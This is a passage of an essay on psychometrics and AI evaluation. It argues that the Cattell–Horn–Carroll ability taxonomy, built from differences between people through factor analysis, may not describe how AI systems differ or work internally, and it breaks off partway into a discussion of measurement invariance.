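# Why taxonomies of human individual differences may misdescribe machine cognition

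## How the human ability taxonomy was built and how it came to be applied to AI

The Cattell–Horn–Carroll (CHC) theory is a taxonomy of human cognitive abilities. It has three levels, with general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as fluid reasoning, acquired knowledge and working memory in the middle, and many narrow abilities at the bottom. Psychologists built it by studying how people's scores on many different tests vary together, and publishers now design most major individually administered intelligence tests around it. Since 2025, AI researchers have used it to define artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI with the full intellectual range of a human being, and to score AI systems ability by ability.

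Psychologists derived their list of human abilities from differences between people. Someone who applies the list to AI may be making either of two claims. The mechanism claim is that the abilities correspond to distinct parts or processes inside one system, so that a language model (a neural network trained to continue text) would contain something that does its reasoning and something else that does its remembering. The differences claim is that AI systems differ from one another along the same dimensions as people, so that a model could be ahead of its rivals in reasoning and behind them in working memory. Either claim can be true without the other. Every car has an engine and brakes, but if cars with better engines always had better brakes, road tests would show only one dimension of quality, not two separate parts. Conversely, cars can differ in ways that don't correspond to any part,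 such as price.

### From test scores to factors

The raw material is a table with a row for each person and a column for each test. For every pair of tests the researcher computes a correlation, a number between −1 and 1 that measures how closely people's standing on one test goes with their standing on the other. If a is a person's deviation from the average on the first test, b the same person's deviation on the second, and S means "sum over everybody", the correlation is

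r = S(ab) / √(S(a²) · S(b²)).

The English psychologist Charles Spearman supplied the classic example. Spearman (1904), in *General Intelligence*, reported these correlations among four subjects at a preparatory school, where "English" stood for all the lessons taught in English, history and geography included:

| | French | English | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classics | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.70 |
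| French | | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| English | | | 0.64 |

All six correlations were positive, and they stayed positive when he added musical talent and the ability to tell two tones apart. The lowest of the resulting fifteen correlations was 0.40. People who do better than average on one cognitive test tend to do better on all the others, a pattern psychologists call the positive manifold.

Factor analysis is a statistical method that explains such a table by a few unobserved variables, called factors. Suppose that one factor lies behind the four school subjects. Each pupil has some level of it, written η, and results in each subject depend on it to some degree. A pupil's score in Classics is then λ₁η + ε₁, the score in French λ₂η + ε₂, and so on for English and mathematics. The number λ is the subject's loading, which is how strongly the score depends on the factor. The remainder ε holds whatever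 is peculiar to that subject, along with errors of measurement. Stacked in a column, the four lines become

y = Λη + ε,

where y is the column of one pupil's four scores, Λ (capital lambda) the column of four loadings and ε the column of four remainders. The loadings are the same for every pupil. What varies from pupil to pupil is η and ε.

Nobody observes η, so the model needs a consequence that one can check against data. Put every score, and η too, on a scale with average 0 and variance 1. Now multiply a pupil's Classics score by the same pupil's French score and average the product over all pupils. The result is the correlation between the two subjects. On the model's side the product expands into λ₁λ₂η² plus three terms that contain a remainder, and these three average out to zero because the model assumes that remainders are unrelated to the factor and to one another. The average of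 η² is 1. What is left is λ₁λ₂: the correlation between two tests equals the product of their loadings. For the whole battery at once this reads

Σ = ΛΦΛᵀ + E.

Σ (capital sigma) is the four-by-four table of correlations, with ones on its diagonal. Λᵀ is Λ with its rows and columns swapped, so that each loading can be multiplied by every other. Φ (phi) holds the variances and correlations of the factors and equals 1 when there is only one factor. E has the variances of the four remainders on its diagonal and zeros everywhere else.

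Loadings of about 0.95 for Classics, 0.86 for French, 0.81 for English and 0.77 for mathematics fit Spearman's data well. They imply a correlation of 0.82 between Classics and French, where he observed 0.83, and the largest error across the six correlations is 0.03. The model fits those six correlations with only four loadings, so a good fit was not guaranteed. The entry in E for mathematics is 1 − 0.77², or 0.41, so the common factor does not account for about two fifths of the variation in mathematics results.

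With more than one factor, Λ has a column for each, and the predicted correlations between tests also depend on Φ. Suppose an invented battery contains vocabulary, general knowledge, number series and picture puzzles. The first two tests load 0.8 and 0.7 on a knowledge factor, the last two load 0.8 and 0.7 on a reasoning factor, and the two factors correlate at 0.6. Vocabulary and general knowledge should then correlate at 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56, while vocabulary and number series, which are connected only through the correlation between the factors, should correlate at 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.38. If a battery yields several correlated factors, Φ is itself a table of correlations, and researchers can factor-analyse it in turn to produce a hierarchy of abilities. The general factor, or g, captures what all the tests in a battery share.

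With two or more factors, the data do not determine a unique Λ. An analyst can recombine its columns, adjust Φ to match, and get exactly the same Σ. Analysts choose among these equivalent solutions, usually preferring one in which each test loads on few factors. They also have to decide how many factors to keep.

### From Spearman to Carroll

Spearman had none of this matrix algebra and worked with ratios of correlations. He was a former army officer who had come to psychology at 34, and he was still a graduate student when he published his table. To correct for unreliable measurement, he divided the correlation between two measures by the square root of the product of each measure's correlation with a repeat of itself. He tested this with target shooting. A man and a woman each fired repeatedly at the same series of numbered bands, and the numbers they hit correlated at 0.52. The man's rounds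 correlated with one another at 0.74 and the woman's at 0.36. The corrected correlation, 0.52 / √(0.74 × 0.36), is about 1, as expected for two people aiming at the same bands.

He then replaced the repeated rounds with groups of different tests. The ratio now estimated how closely what one group had in common matched what another group had in common, and it averaged 1.00 across twelve pairs of groups. He concluded that dissimilar intellectual activities correlate only because all of them depend on "some common fundamental Function (or group of Functions)". He left open what the function was, calling that "a later and very different task". He also reported an exception in which two Latin exercises and two French ones gave a ratio of 0.86, so about a quarter of what each pair had in common belonged to that pair alone.

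Much of the later work concerned such leftovers. According to Revelle's *Charles Spearman* (2014), Cyril Burt, Godfrey Thomson and the American psychologist Louis Thurstone opposed the idea that a test measures only general intelligence and something specific to that test. They showed that tests fall into groups, each with its own factor, and these factors came to be known as primary mental abilities. But the group factors correlate, so factoring them in turn brings back a general factor, at a higher level, that runs through every test.

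Raymond Cattell, a student of Spearman's, divided the general factor into fluid ability (Gf), which is reasoning about problems for which one has no learned procedure, and crystallised ability (Gc), which is knowledge and skill acquired from schooling and culture. His student John Horn added further broad abilities and denied that any general ability stood above them. John Carroll, who had written his doctorate under Thurstone, held that there was a general ability. From 1981 he collected and reanalysed more than 460 sets of test data, and he published the results in 1993 in *Human Cognitive Abilities*. The datasets had appeared between 1925 and 1987 and came from nineteen countries, according to *Towards a Model of Valued Human Cognitive Abilities*, a systematic review from an African perspective. Carroll found factors at three levels of generality, which he called strata: narrow, broad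 and general.

The fullest account of how the two theories came to be treated as one is by Kevin McGrew, a psychologist who worked with both Horn and Carroll and helped write the Woodcock–Johnson intelligence tests. According to his *Carroll's Three-Stratum (3S) Cognitive Ability Theory at 30 Years* (McGrew, 2023), Carroll, Horn and the test author Richard Woodcock met in Dallas in March 1986, and the meeting led to the first individually administered test battery based on Cattell–Horn theory. In 1999 Woodcock persuaded Horn and Carroll to accept a common label, "Cattell–Horn–Carroll", so that the teams working on two overlapping tests could communicate. McGrew calls the arrangement "more akin to an arranged marriage", and both men were soon unhappy that people took it for a joint theory. They still disagreed about g. Horn regarded it as a statistical abstraction, while Carroll thought it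 might reflect something biological, though he allowed that it could be a "mathematical artifact". McGrew now recommends the plural, "CHC theories".

Critics have complained of circular reasoning, since the Woodcock–Johnson tests were built to fit the theory and data from them were then cited as evidence for it. McGrew concedes that the complaint had force in the early years but considers it moot today, partly because a later analysis pooled six batteries and more than 3,900 people and supported the CHC classification of 65 of 66 tests. McGrew is not neutral, but the pooled analysis is better evidence than one publisher's norms could be.

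### The three levels

An analysis that Carroll and McGrew began in May 2003, weeks before Carroll's death, shows how strongly individual tests relate to the taxonomy's factors. It used the scores of 1,618 people aged 14 to 19 on 46 Woodcock–Johnson tests. In the version McGrew completed in 2022, every test loads directly on g and on one or more of ten broad factors. The loadings on g run from 0.25 to 0.86, and 35 of the 46 are at least 0.50. Examples of loadings on the broad factors are 0.65 for Picture Vocabulary on acquired knowledge, 0.54 for Concept Formation (an induction task) on fluid reasoning, and 0.48 for Memory for Names on learning.

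Some of the results were unexpected. A test of following spoken directions, which psychologists classify as a measure of working memory, loaded 0.40 on fluid reasoning. Processing speed split into a cognitive and an academic factor, and McGrew had to merge the two in other versions of the model because they were negatively correlated. These results are consistent with Carroll's view that factor analysis is a mixture of art and science.

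The broad abilities are divided into narrow ones. Fluid reasoning includes induction, deduction and quantitative reasoning, and visual processing includes the mental manipulation of shapes, spatial scanning and visual memory. The number of abilities depends on the edition. *Giftedness*, a review of theories of giftedness, lists eight broad and over seventy narrow abilities in Carroll's 1993 model, while McGrew's later list has sixteen broad ones, including smell, touch and bodily movement. The framework is designed to be revised, so the list of CHC abilities changes slightly each decade.

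Carroll thought that if people's scores on two tests are uncorrelated, the underlying processes are probably different. He was much more cautious about inferring a shared process from a shared factor, since a factor need not be a cause at work inside any one person. He defined an ability by the tasks a person can perform.

### The definition of AGI

In October 2025, more than thirty researchers, including McGrew, proposed defining AGI with this taxonomy. *A Definition of AGI*, by Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, counts an AI as AGI if it matches or exceeds a well-educated adult in both versatility, meaning breadth across abilities, and proficiency, meaning depth in each. To make the definition measurable, they used CHC, which they considered the most empirically validated model of human cognition, and adapted tests that psychologists had developed for people. They said they wanted to find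 out whether AI systems have the narrow abilities that humans have.

Hendrycks and colleagues assessed each ability separately because a system can succeed at a broad task by using one strength to compensate for a weakness elsewhere, which they call a "capability contortion". A model that cannot store new experiences may get by if its user pastes the entire history of a project into its input. A model that recalls facts unreliably may look them up with a search tool. Success on the overall task then gives a misleading picture of which abilities the system has.

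The framework has ten components, each worth a tenth of the total. The middle column below lists the CHC broad ability closest to each component.

| Component | Nearest CHC broad ability | Examples of what the tests cover |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Acquired knowledge (Gc) | common sense, knowledge of subject areas |
| Reading and writing | Reading and writing (Grw) | comprehension, composition, English usage |
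| Mathematical ability | Quantitative knowledge (Gq) | arithmetic, algebra, probability, calculus |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Fluid reasoning (Gf) | deduction, induction, planning, theory of mind |
| Working memory | Working memory (Gwm) | recalling and updating lists, images and sounds |
| Long-term memory storage | Learning (Gl) | recalling yesterday's story, name or address |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Retrieval fluency (Gr) | producing many ideas quickly, avoiding false "recall" |
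| Visual processing | Visual processing (Gv) | recognising and generating images, mental rotation |
| Auditory processing | Auditory processing (Ga) | speech recognition, rhythm, musical judgement |
| Speed | Processing speed (Gs) | searching, comparing, reaction time |

Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately left out bodily abilities. They also included some items with no obvious counterpart in tests for people, such as the quality of a synthesised voice. In August 2026 the project's page had the same definition and ten components, grouped under acquired knowledge, perception, central executive and output.

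The total is a different kind of quantity from g. Psychologists estimate g from the correlations among tests, and the loadings determine how much each test counts towards it. Hendrycks and colleagues fixed their weights in advance to reward breadth, and acknowledge that other weightings would be reasonable. They recommend reporting all ten scores along with the total, since a sum can hide a severe weakness in one ability.

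They chose their theory based on evidence about people, but the two claims need evidence about machines. They come close to the mechanism claim when they write of deficits in "foundational cognitive machinery" and compare intelligence to an engine whose weakest part limits its power. Elsewhere they describe the framework as a collection of tasks that anyone can grade with the best tests available at the time, which commits them to much less.

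Other papers soon adopted the scheme. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) makes the most explicit case for applying it to machines. It argues that human abilities depend on one another, and a severe deficiency in one domain usually impairs a person's overall functioning, so a measure of AI should require adequacy in every domain at once. This premise is a finding about humans, and we would first need to know whether an artificial system's abilities depend on one another in the same way. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) takes five broad task domains for AI from CHC. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) matches the ten AGI components to CHC broad abilities and then reduces them to two dimensions for its model.

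Testers can use CHC more modestly, to check that a battery covers more than one familiar kind of task. As *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) points out, this does not establish that artificial systems reproduce the pattern of correlations from which psychologists derived the taxonomy. Showing that requires scores from many systems. Hendrycks and colleagues scored only two, GPT-4 at 27% and GPT-5 at 57%. With two systems, any two tests that each give them different scores correlate at exactly 1 or −1, regardless of the underlying abilities.

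## What differences between people can show about how one mind works

Scores from many AI systems could show whether they differ along the same dimensions as people. It is harder to tell whether those scores could reveal anything about how a single system works inside, a problem psychologists faced with people long before language models existed. Psychologists derive factors from differences among the members of a group, and the method doesn't guarantee that a factor corresponds to a part or process inside any member.

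### Einstein's intelligence

Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2003) argue in *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables* that when a factor model fits test scores well, the fit supports only a claim about groups, namely that differences in intelligence between people cause differences in their test scores. Psychologists who fit these models often take a good fit as support for the idea that intelligence is at work within each person. The paper opens with a sentence that reflects this idea and that most people would accept, which is that Einstein could not have come up with E = mc² without his extraordinary intelligence.

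Suppose the model gives people at John's level of intelligence a 0.70 probability of answering a question correctly. John may be inconsistent, so that if we asked him the question many times, erasing his memory after each attempt, he would be right 70% of the time. Or everyone may be perfectly consistent, with 70% of the people at John's level always answering correctly and the other 30% always failing. The data contain only one answer per person, so they look the same in both cases and the model fits equally well. To draw conclusions about John from the group, a researcher has to assume that the model describes variation within each person as well as differences between people. Researchers can't test this assumption on human beings because they can't erase a person's memory between attempts.

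Calling a factor the cause of one person's scores is also a problem, because a cause has to vary along with its effect, and in a standard factor model each person's level on the factor is constant. Borsboom and colleagues think the natural reply, that Einstein would have scored lower if he had been less intelligent, is really a comparison between people. "If Einstein had had John's intelligence" expresses the fact that Einstein outscores John because he is more intelligent than John, and "if Einstein had had the intelligence of a fruit fly" expresses a difference between humans and flies. Neither describes how Einstein's intellect is organised. Inferring a causal force within Einstein from such comparisons commits the fallacy of division, which attributes to a member what is true of the group. Even a thousand successful replications of the factor model on data from different people would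 not justify that inference.

With height, a change within one person has the same effect as a difference between two people. If Einstein puts on platform shoes, he can reach the upper shelves, just as a taller person could. Somebody would have to show that the same is true of intelligence.

Borsboom and colleagues then describe Einstein answering a test question that asks him to continue the series 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8. He holds the numbers in working memory, recalls how to add, tries out some rules, sees that each number is the sum of the previous two, and writes 13. The account never mentions intelligence, but it does mention working memory, which is also the name of a CHC broad ability. The example therefore seems to count more heavily against g than against the broad abilities. But our reason to believe that working memory exists inside a person comes mostly from experiments on how individuals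 remember, not from correlations among people's memory scores. The same score also doesn't imply the same process. John and his nephew Peter may be equally intelligent and fail the same question, John because he can't remember a series of patterns and Peter because he can't imagine rotating a shape.

Factors may still be real. Borsboom and colleagues argue that factor analysts have to treat them as real, because a tester who ranks John above Jane admits that the ranking could be mistaken, and it can only be mistaken if there is a fact about which of them is higher on the factor. They suggest that a factor may be a real property of a population that none of its members has, much as a country can have an unequal distribution of income though no citizen does.

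### When the group matches the individual

The psychologist Peter Molenaar explained in 2004 that a group's statistics can stand in for a person's when behaviour is ergodic, a term from physics. According to Borsboom and Haslbeck (2024), in *Integrating Intra- and Interindividual Phenomena in Psychological Theories*, ergodicity has two parts. Each person's behaviour must be stationary, meaning its averages, variances and correlations don't drift over time. People must also be homogeneous, meaning the same model generates everyone's behaviour. A gas is roughly ergodic, because one particle followed for a long time yields the same statistics as all the particles at one moment.

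Unlike gas particles, people learn, which violates the stationarity condition, and they differ from one another in kind. Molenaar and his collaborators simulated a population in which one individual's scores followed a one-factor model, another's a two-factor model, and so on. When they fitted a factor model to everybody's scores at a single moment, one or two factors gave an excellent fit, even if most of the simulated individuals had a different structure.

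A relationship that holds across people can reverse within one person. Faster typists tend to make fewer errors because they are more skilled, but any one typist makes more errors when typing faster.

Fisher, Medaglia and Jeronimus (2018) examined how often patterns across a group differ from patterns within an individual in *Lack of group-to-individual generalizability is a threat to human subjects research*. They reanalysed six datasets in which people had reported their moods, or had their heart activity recorded, many times. For nine pairs of variables, such as depressed mood and worry, they computed the correlation across all the people on one occasion and across all of one person's occasions.

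Depressed mood and worry had an average correlation of 0.71 in the group and 0.40 within individuals, whose correlations ranged from −0.11 to 0.89. The average group and individual correlations roughly agreed for four of the nine pairs and disagreed for five. In all nine, the standard deviation of the correlations across individuals was 2.1 to 4 times that of the group correlations across occasions.

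That ratio is a little less striking than it sounds, because the group correlations all came from repeated measurements of the same people and would be expected to stay close together. The more important point is that the individuals differ by more than chance would explain. With about 130 independent observations per person, chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about 0.07 in correlations around 0.40. The observed standard deviation was 0.22, and it was still 0.21 after Fisher and colleagues removed the carry-over from one moment to the next.

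Adolf and Fried, in *Ergodicity is sufficient but not necessary for group-to-individual generalizability*, objected that Fisher and colleagues had stated the condition too strictly. This seems right, since a particular conclusion can carry over from group to individual even if not every statistic matches, as the four agreeing pairs suggest. But a researcher then needs some other reason to expect the conclusion to carry over.

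The closest test for abilities, as opposed to moods or heartbeats, is *Within-person structures of daily cognitive performance differ from between-person structures* (Schmiedek, Lövdén and colleagues, 2020). In this study, 101 adults in their twenties and early thirties worked on nine tasks on about 100 days over six months. Three tasks measured perceptual speed, three working memory and three episodic memory, which here meant recalling lists and positions shown shortly before. This gave each participant a separate table of correlations, showing which tasks that person tended to do well on the same days.

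Schmiedek and colleagues compared these tables with the one for differences between people by measuring how much information is lost when one table stands in for another, which is zero if the tables are identical. The average distance was 5.90, compared with an expected 0.85 if the group's table had generated each person's data. For scale, replacing the group's table with one in which the three abilities were unrelated gave a distance of 0.80, and replacing it with one that had only a single general factor gave a distance of 11.36.

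The general factor was much weaker within people than between them. The researchers used an index of how evenly all nine tasks share in the main common dimension, with a maximum of 3. Differences between people scored 2.93, and daily variation within a person scored 2.08. The within-person score fell to 1.06 after the researchers removed slow trends such as improvement with practice. With those trends removed, the group's correlations predicted a participant's good and bad days no better than guessing that every day would be average, for almost all the tasks.

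However, when Schmiedek and colleagues averaged the 101 individual tables, the average fitted the familiar hierarchy of three abilities below a general factor, though they advise caution about the fit statistics. Most individuals departed from this hierarchy in their own ways. Even the individual tables don't map the mind's parts. They show what fluctuates together from day to day, which may include motivation, and they would not reveal a process that worked equally well every day.

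### One pattern, several mechanisms

The mismatch between levels matters more because different kinds of mind could produce the same correlations between people. As Borsboom and colleagues point out, a model with five continuous factors and a model with six distinct types of people imply the same correlations, so the "Big Five" personality dimensions could equally be a "Big Six" of personality types. Similarly, at least three different accounts of the individual mind predict positive correlations among all tests, and hence a general factor.

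The oldest is the sampling model of Godfrey Thomson, one of Spearman's early critics. Suppose that a mind has 1,000 small elements, and that people's strengths on them are independent, so that being strong on one says nothing about being strong on another. Each test draws on a random 500 of them, and a person's score is the sum of their strengths on those 500. Two tests will have about 250 elements in common. If each element has a variance of 1, each test has a variance of 500, and the covariance between the two tests, which comes only from the shared elements, is about 250. The correlation is therefore

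r = 250 / √(500 × 500) = 0.5.

With this many elements, chance has little effect, and about 95% of pairs of tests would correlate between 0.47 and 0.53. A factor analyst would find that one general factor fits the data excellently, with every test loading about 0.71 on it (since 0.71 × 0.71 is 0.5), even though nothing in the setup acts as a single common cause.

The argument also holds when tests use fractions of the elements other than half. If one test draws on a fraction p of them and another on a fraction q, the expected correlation is √p × √q. As in the one-factor model, this is the product of two loadings, and each test's loading is the square root of the fraction it uses. The loadings that fit Spearman's four school subjects would arise if Classics drew at random on 90% of a pupil's elements, French on 74%, English on 66% and mathematics on 59%.

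Thomson's model can also produce what look like broad abilities. Two vocabulary tests that happen to share 350 of their 500 elements will correlate at 0.7, more highly than either does with other tests, and an analyst will report a verbal factor. The general factor in this model tracks the total of a person's strengths over all 1,000 elements, but that total summarizes the strengths rather than causing them. Borsboom and colleagues make the same point about socioeconomic status, which researchers compute from income, education and neighbourhood. A pay rise increases a person's status rather than resulting from it.

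Han van der Maas and colleagues proposed a different mechanism, mutualism, in 2006. In their model a mind does contain separate abilities, and the limits that each would reach on its own are unrelated across people. As a child develops, however, the abilities help one another grow. A larger vocabulary makes it easier to follow an explanation, for example, and better reasoning makes it easier to work out what a new word means. In the simplest case there are two abilities, with final levels x₁ and x₂ and separate limits K₁ and K₂:

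x₁ = K₁ + c·x₂ and x₂ = K₂ + c·x₁,

where c is the strength of the help. If K₁ and K₂ are uncorrelated and vary equally, the final levels correlate at 2c / (1 + c²). With c at 0.27 this comes to 0.5, the same as in Thomson's example. With many abilities that all help one another, every correlation is positive and a general factor appears, although no general ability was there at the start.

Process overlap theory, which Kristof Kovacs and Andrew Conway published in 2016, lies somewhere in between. They hold that a test question calls on several processes. Some, such as the control of attention, are needed for nearly every kind of test, and others only for verbal or only for spatial material. Strength in one kind of process can't make up for weakness in another. If someone has a 0.6 chance of meeting a question's attentional demands and a 0.9 chance of meeting its verbal demands, the chance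 of a correct answer is 0.54, and perfect verbal ability would raise it only to 0.60. Because the general processes limit performance on so many tests, scores on all kinds of tests correlate. Kovacs and Conway regard g as an index of this overlap and don't believe any process corresponds to it.

These accounts have different implications for the mechanism claim. In a mutualist mind the separate abilities exist, in Thomson's there are only tiny elements that tests happen to group, and under process overlap theory there are distinct processes, but they need not correspond to the broad abilities. We can't tell which account is right from an ordinary table of correlations, because each account can reproduce it. Other evidence might distinguish them. For instance, if mutualism is true, a child's gains in one ability should be followed by gains in others.

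### Must a cause act within the person?

The strongest reply comes from the philosopher Naftali Weinberger, who argued in 2015 that a factor can't cause differences between people unless it is also a cause within at least one of them. He relied on Judea Pearl's theory of causation, on which X causes Y if intervening to change X would change Y. *What is causal about individual differences?* (Borsboom, 2015) summarizes his argument as saying that a variable that is a cause in a population must be a cause in at least some part of it, and that the smallest such part is an individual. On this argument, anyone who claims that differences in g cause differences in test scores must also accept that changing at least one person's g would change that person's scores.

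Borsboom thinks this doesn't quite follow. In a typical model, the statement that John's g is 1 means only that 84% of the population are below him. We could set his g to 0 by doing something to his brain, but we could also do it by leaving him alone and raising the rest of the population until he is average. Similarly, Vincenzo Nibali wore the yellow jersey in the 2014 Tour de France because he finished first, but he could have lost it without riding any slower if someone else had ridden faster. Smoking is different because whether John smokes doesn't depend on how he compares with other people.

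The reply shows that the factor can consistently be read as a cause between people, but this reading is very limited. It works only if John's test score is also expressed relative to the group. If he answers 40 questions correctly, he still answers 40 after everyone else has improved, so a cause of this kind can't explain how he answered them. Borsboom concedes that he doesn't find the purely between-person reading "desirable, plausible, or sensible", and notes that searching for genes for intelligence hardly makes sense under it. He also sees much to be said for Weinberger's conclusion from a practical point of view. Weinberger's argument concerns only what psychologists must accept if they call g a cause, and provides no evidence that g is one.

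Borsboom and Haslbeck later proposed a way to connect the two levels. The researcher writes a theory of how an individual works as a mathematical or computational model, simulates many individuals with different settings of the model, and checks whether the simulated population shows the patterns found in real ones. A theory that fails the check loses credibility. Several theories may pass, in which case the data can't show which is right. Thomson's model, mutualism and process overlap theory are theories of this kind, and all three pass the test of producing positive correlations.

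Borsboom and Haslbeck's main example is a computational model of panic disorder. In an earlier version, simulated people who had panic attacks always went on to develop persistent worry and avoidance. A large survey showed that some real people have occasional attacks and nothing more, so the modellers added a component for a person's beliefs about whether they can cope without fleeing. Data about differences between people had exposed a mistake in a theory about what happens within one person. Borsboom and Haslbeck also mention that we know smoking causes cancer largely from comparisons between people.

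Differences between people are much weaker evidence for how one mind works than the workings of each mind are for how people will differ. In one well-studied model of quick decisions, a person accumulates noisy evidence until it reaches a threshold. If people differ in the settings of this process, their right and wrong answers will follow one of the standard models that testers use for differences between people. Evidence for the decision process therefore supports the testers' model, but a good fit of the testers' model doesn't show that anyone decides this way.

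### A single AI model

The human factor structure alone gives no reason to expect separate reasoning and memory components inside a language model, because it didn't establish such components inside people either. Arguing from the CHC taxonomy to the insides of a model takes two leaps, first from differences between people to the workings of one person, and then from that person to a machine. Evidence that AI resembles people would help only with the second. Finding a clean reasoning factor across a hundred language models wouldn't be enough to show that each has a reasoning component, since a hundred systems built on Thomson's plan could yield one too.

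A language model could still have such components for other reasons, and mutualism shows that distinct abilities can underlie a strong general factor. The argument also doesn't count against the differences claim, or against testing a model on reasoning problems and reporting how many it solves.

Some of the obstacles apply only to human subjects. Researchers can't ask John the same question a thousand times with his memory wiped in between, but they can do this with a language model by starting each time from the same state. They could then find out whether 0.70 describes one inconsistent model or a group of consistent ones. They can also change something inside one model, leave the others alone, and see which scores move together, an intervention that Weinberger and Borsboom could only imagine. But a model with fixed internal settings and no randomness in its output gives essentially the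 same answer on every occasion, so it has no natural variation to analyse. Experimenters have to create the variation by altering the wording, the training or the components, and the structure they find will depend on which they alter.

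## Why the abilities found depend on who is tested

The differences claim doesn't depend on what goes on inside a single mind, but the evidence for it depends on who is tested. A factor analysis can find only differences that exist in the group that took the tests. An ability that everyone in the group has to the same degree adds nothing to the correlations, however much each member relies on it, and neither does an ability that everyone lacks. Because of this population dependence, human test scores can't show whether AI systems differ along the same dimensions as people do.

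### How an ability disappears

Suppose two tests each load 0.8 on one ability, which has a variance of 1 in the group tested. The ability contributes 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 to each test's variance, and other sources contribute the remaining 0.36 of a total of 1. The two tests correlate at 0.64, the product of their loadings.

Now give the same tests to a group whose members all have exactly the same level of the ability. The tests work as they did before, and a higher level would still raise both scores at the same rate, but nobody has a higher level. Scores differ only because of the remainders, which are unrelated, so the correlation is 0. An analyst who saw only this group would conclude that the two tests have nothing in common. If φ is the variance of the ability in a group, the correlation is

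r = 0.64φ / (0.64φ + 0.36),

which gives 0.88 when φ is 4, 0.64 when it is 1, 0.31 when it is 0.25, and 0 when it is 0.

Correlations use only deviations from the average, so the group's average level doesn't appear in the formula. A hundred models that all reason equally well would not produce a reasoning factor, and neither would a hundred that can't reason at all. The missing factor wouldn't count against the mechanism claim, since a process can operate the same way in every member of a group.

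A test can also miss an ability on which the group's members differ if its questions cover too narrow a range of difficulty, as Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) point out in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*. If everyone answers every question correctly, for example, there is no variation in scores to analyse.

Pooling two groups of models can produce a factor that neither group shows alone. Suppose that two tests are uncorrelated among older models and also among newer ones, and that each test has a variance of 1 within each group, but the newer models average two points higher on both tests. In an equal mixture of the two groups, the tests have a covariance of 1 and a variance of 2 each, so they correlate at 0.5.

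### What people share and models may not

Because the abilities found depend on who is tested, CHC may leave out capacities that all healthy adults share. One candidate is understanding what a test question asks for. Zhou and colleagues rated questions by how much of each of 18 abilities they demand, and plotted how often 15 language models succeeded at each level of demand. They then extended the curves down to zero demand, where anyone who understands the question should get it right. For some weak early models, the curves started far below 100%, which they attributed to a lack of "instructability".

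Their battery had no questions with zero demand, so this is an extrapolation from harder questions, but it is still a plausible example of population dependence in both directions. Adults who take intelligence tests rarely fail to understand that they are supposed to answer the questions, and CHC has no broad ability for this, but language models have differed in it considerably.

Test-takers also differ in whether they have seen the questions before. People taking an intelligence test normally have not, but a model's training data may have included the questions, so the model may succeed from memory. Zhou and colleagues rate how unusual each question is partly to allow for this. If some models in a sample had been trained on the questions of several tests and others had not, scores on those tests would correlate, and an analyst could easily mistake the resulting factor for reasoning.

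Models also differ in size and in the amount of data used to train them. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* that scores on different benchmarks (standard sets of test questions for AI) may correlate simply because they all reflect this combination of size and data, which may or may not be the same thing as intelligence.

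Researchers have other ways to discover capacities that everyone shares. An experimenter can vary the task instead of relying on differences between people, and a patient who has lost a capacity through brain injury shows that other people have it. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, used this sort of evidence for a list of ten faculties that Google DeepMind proposes for testing AI. The list includes attention and metacognition (knowledge and control of one's own thinking) as separate faculties, while neither is among the ten components of the AGI definition. This contrast is only suggestive, because people do differ in attention and list-makers group abilities in different ways. Burnell and colleagues also think that some aspects of human cognition probably don't matter for machines, and that artificial systems probably have cognitive processes that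 humans lack, though they don't name any.

### A stable population and diverse tests

The rating method with 18 abilities is called ADeLe. In their 2026 essay *Why It Matters and Why the AI Community Should Adopt It*, the ADeLe Team explain why they use it instead of factor analysis. They accept that factor analysis has worked for people, but argue that its results can be read as abilities only if the population is stable and the tests are diverse. They think AI meets neither condition.

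Human abilities keep a similar structure for decades, so what psychologists learn from one generation holds for the next. AI developers, however, release more capable models every few months. An ability that separates strong models from weak ones this year may be shared by all of them next year, and it will then drop out of the analysis, as in the example of the two tests. Zhou and colleagues conclude that researchers would need to reconsider the results of any such analysis every year.

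The tests in a battery need to be diverse because a factor is something that several tests share. If fewer than two tests depend on an ability, no factor for that ability can appear. Psychologists spent decades assembling batteries that cover the range of human abilities, whereas analysts of language models have relied on small sets of existing benchmarks, in one case mostly reasoning and mathematics. The ADeLe Team say that AI may need different tests from people, just as children need different tests from adults.

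Published analyses of language models disagree about the number of factors, and the ADeLe Team blame these two failures. Their explanation is plausible, but they are also recommending a competing method, and the analysts' choice of statistical technique could contribute too.

Another of their arguments doesn't work. They find it inconsistent to say that language models have only one to three underlying capabilities and also that the models' abilities are jagged, meaning excellent on some tasks and poor on others that seem no harder. Both can be true, because the number of factors depends on how models differ from one another, not on how much one model's results vary from task to task. Suppose every model is good at examinations and bad at visual puzzles, and better models are better at both. One factor then describes all the differences between models, yet every model has a jagged profile.

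A population has to be defined before anyone can ask whether it is stable. The makers of a personality test can specify English-speaking adults aged 18 to 89 and draw a sample. Sühr and colleagues point out that there is no agreed equivalent for language models. One public leaderboard listed about 4,500 models, but many were variants of a very few originals, so a sample of all 4,500 would give great weight to the originals people modified most. Researchers also disagree about whether a model counts as one individual or as a population, since the same model can answer as many different characters.

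### Measuring the same thing in two groups

Suppose that somebody analysed a large and varied set of models and found a factor on which all the reasoning tests load. Calling it "fluid reasoning" would not make it the ability that psychologists measure in people. For that the tests need measurement invariance, the condition that a test measures the same thing in the same way in two groups. Sühr and colleagues use a definition that Meredith gave in 1993:

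F(y | η, g) = F(y | η).

Here F is the distribution of scores y, η is a level on the ability and g is the group. Once we know a test-taker's level on the ability, knowing their group should not help us predict their score.

In a factor model, a score is now

y = α + λη + ε,

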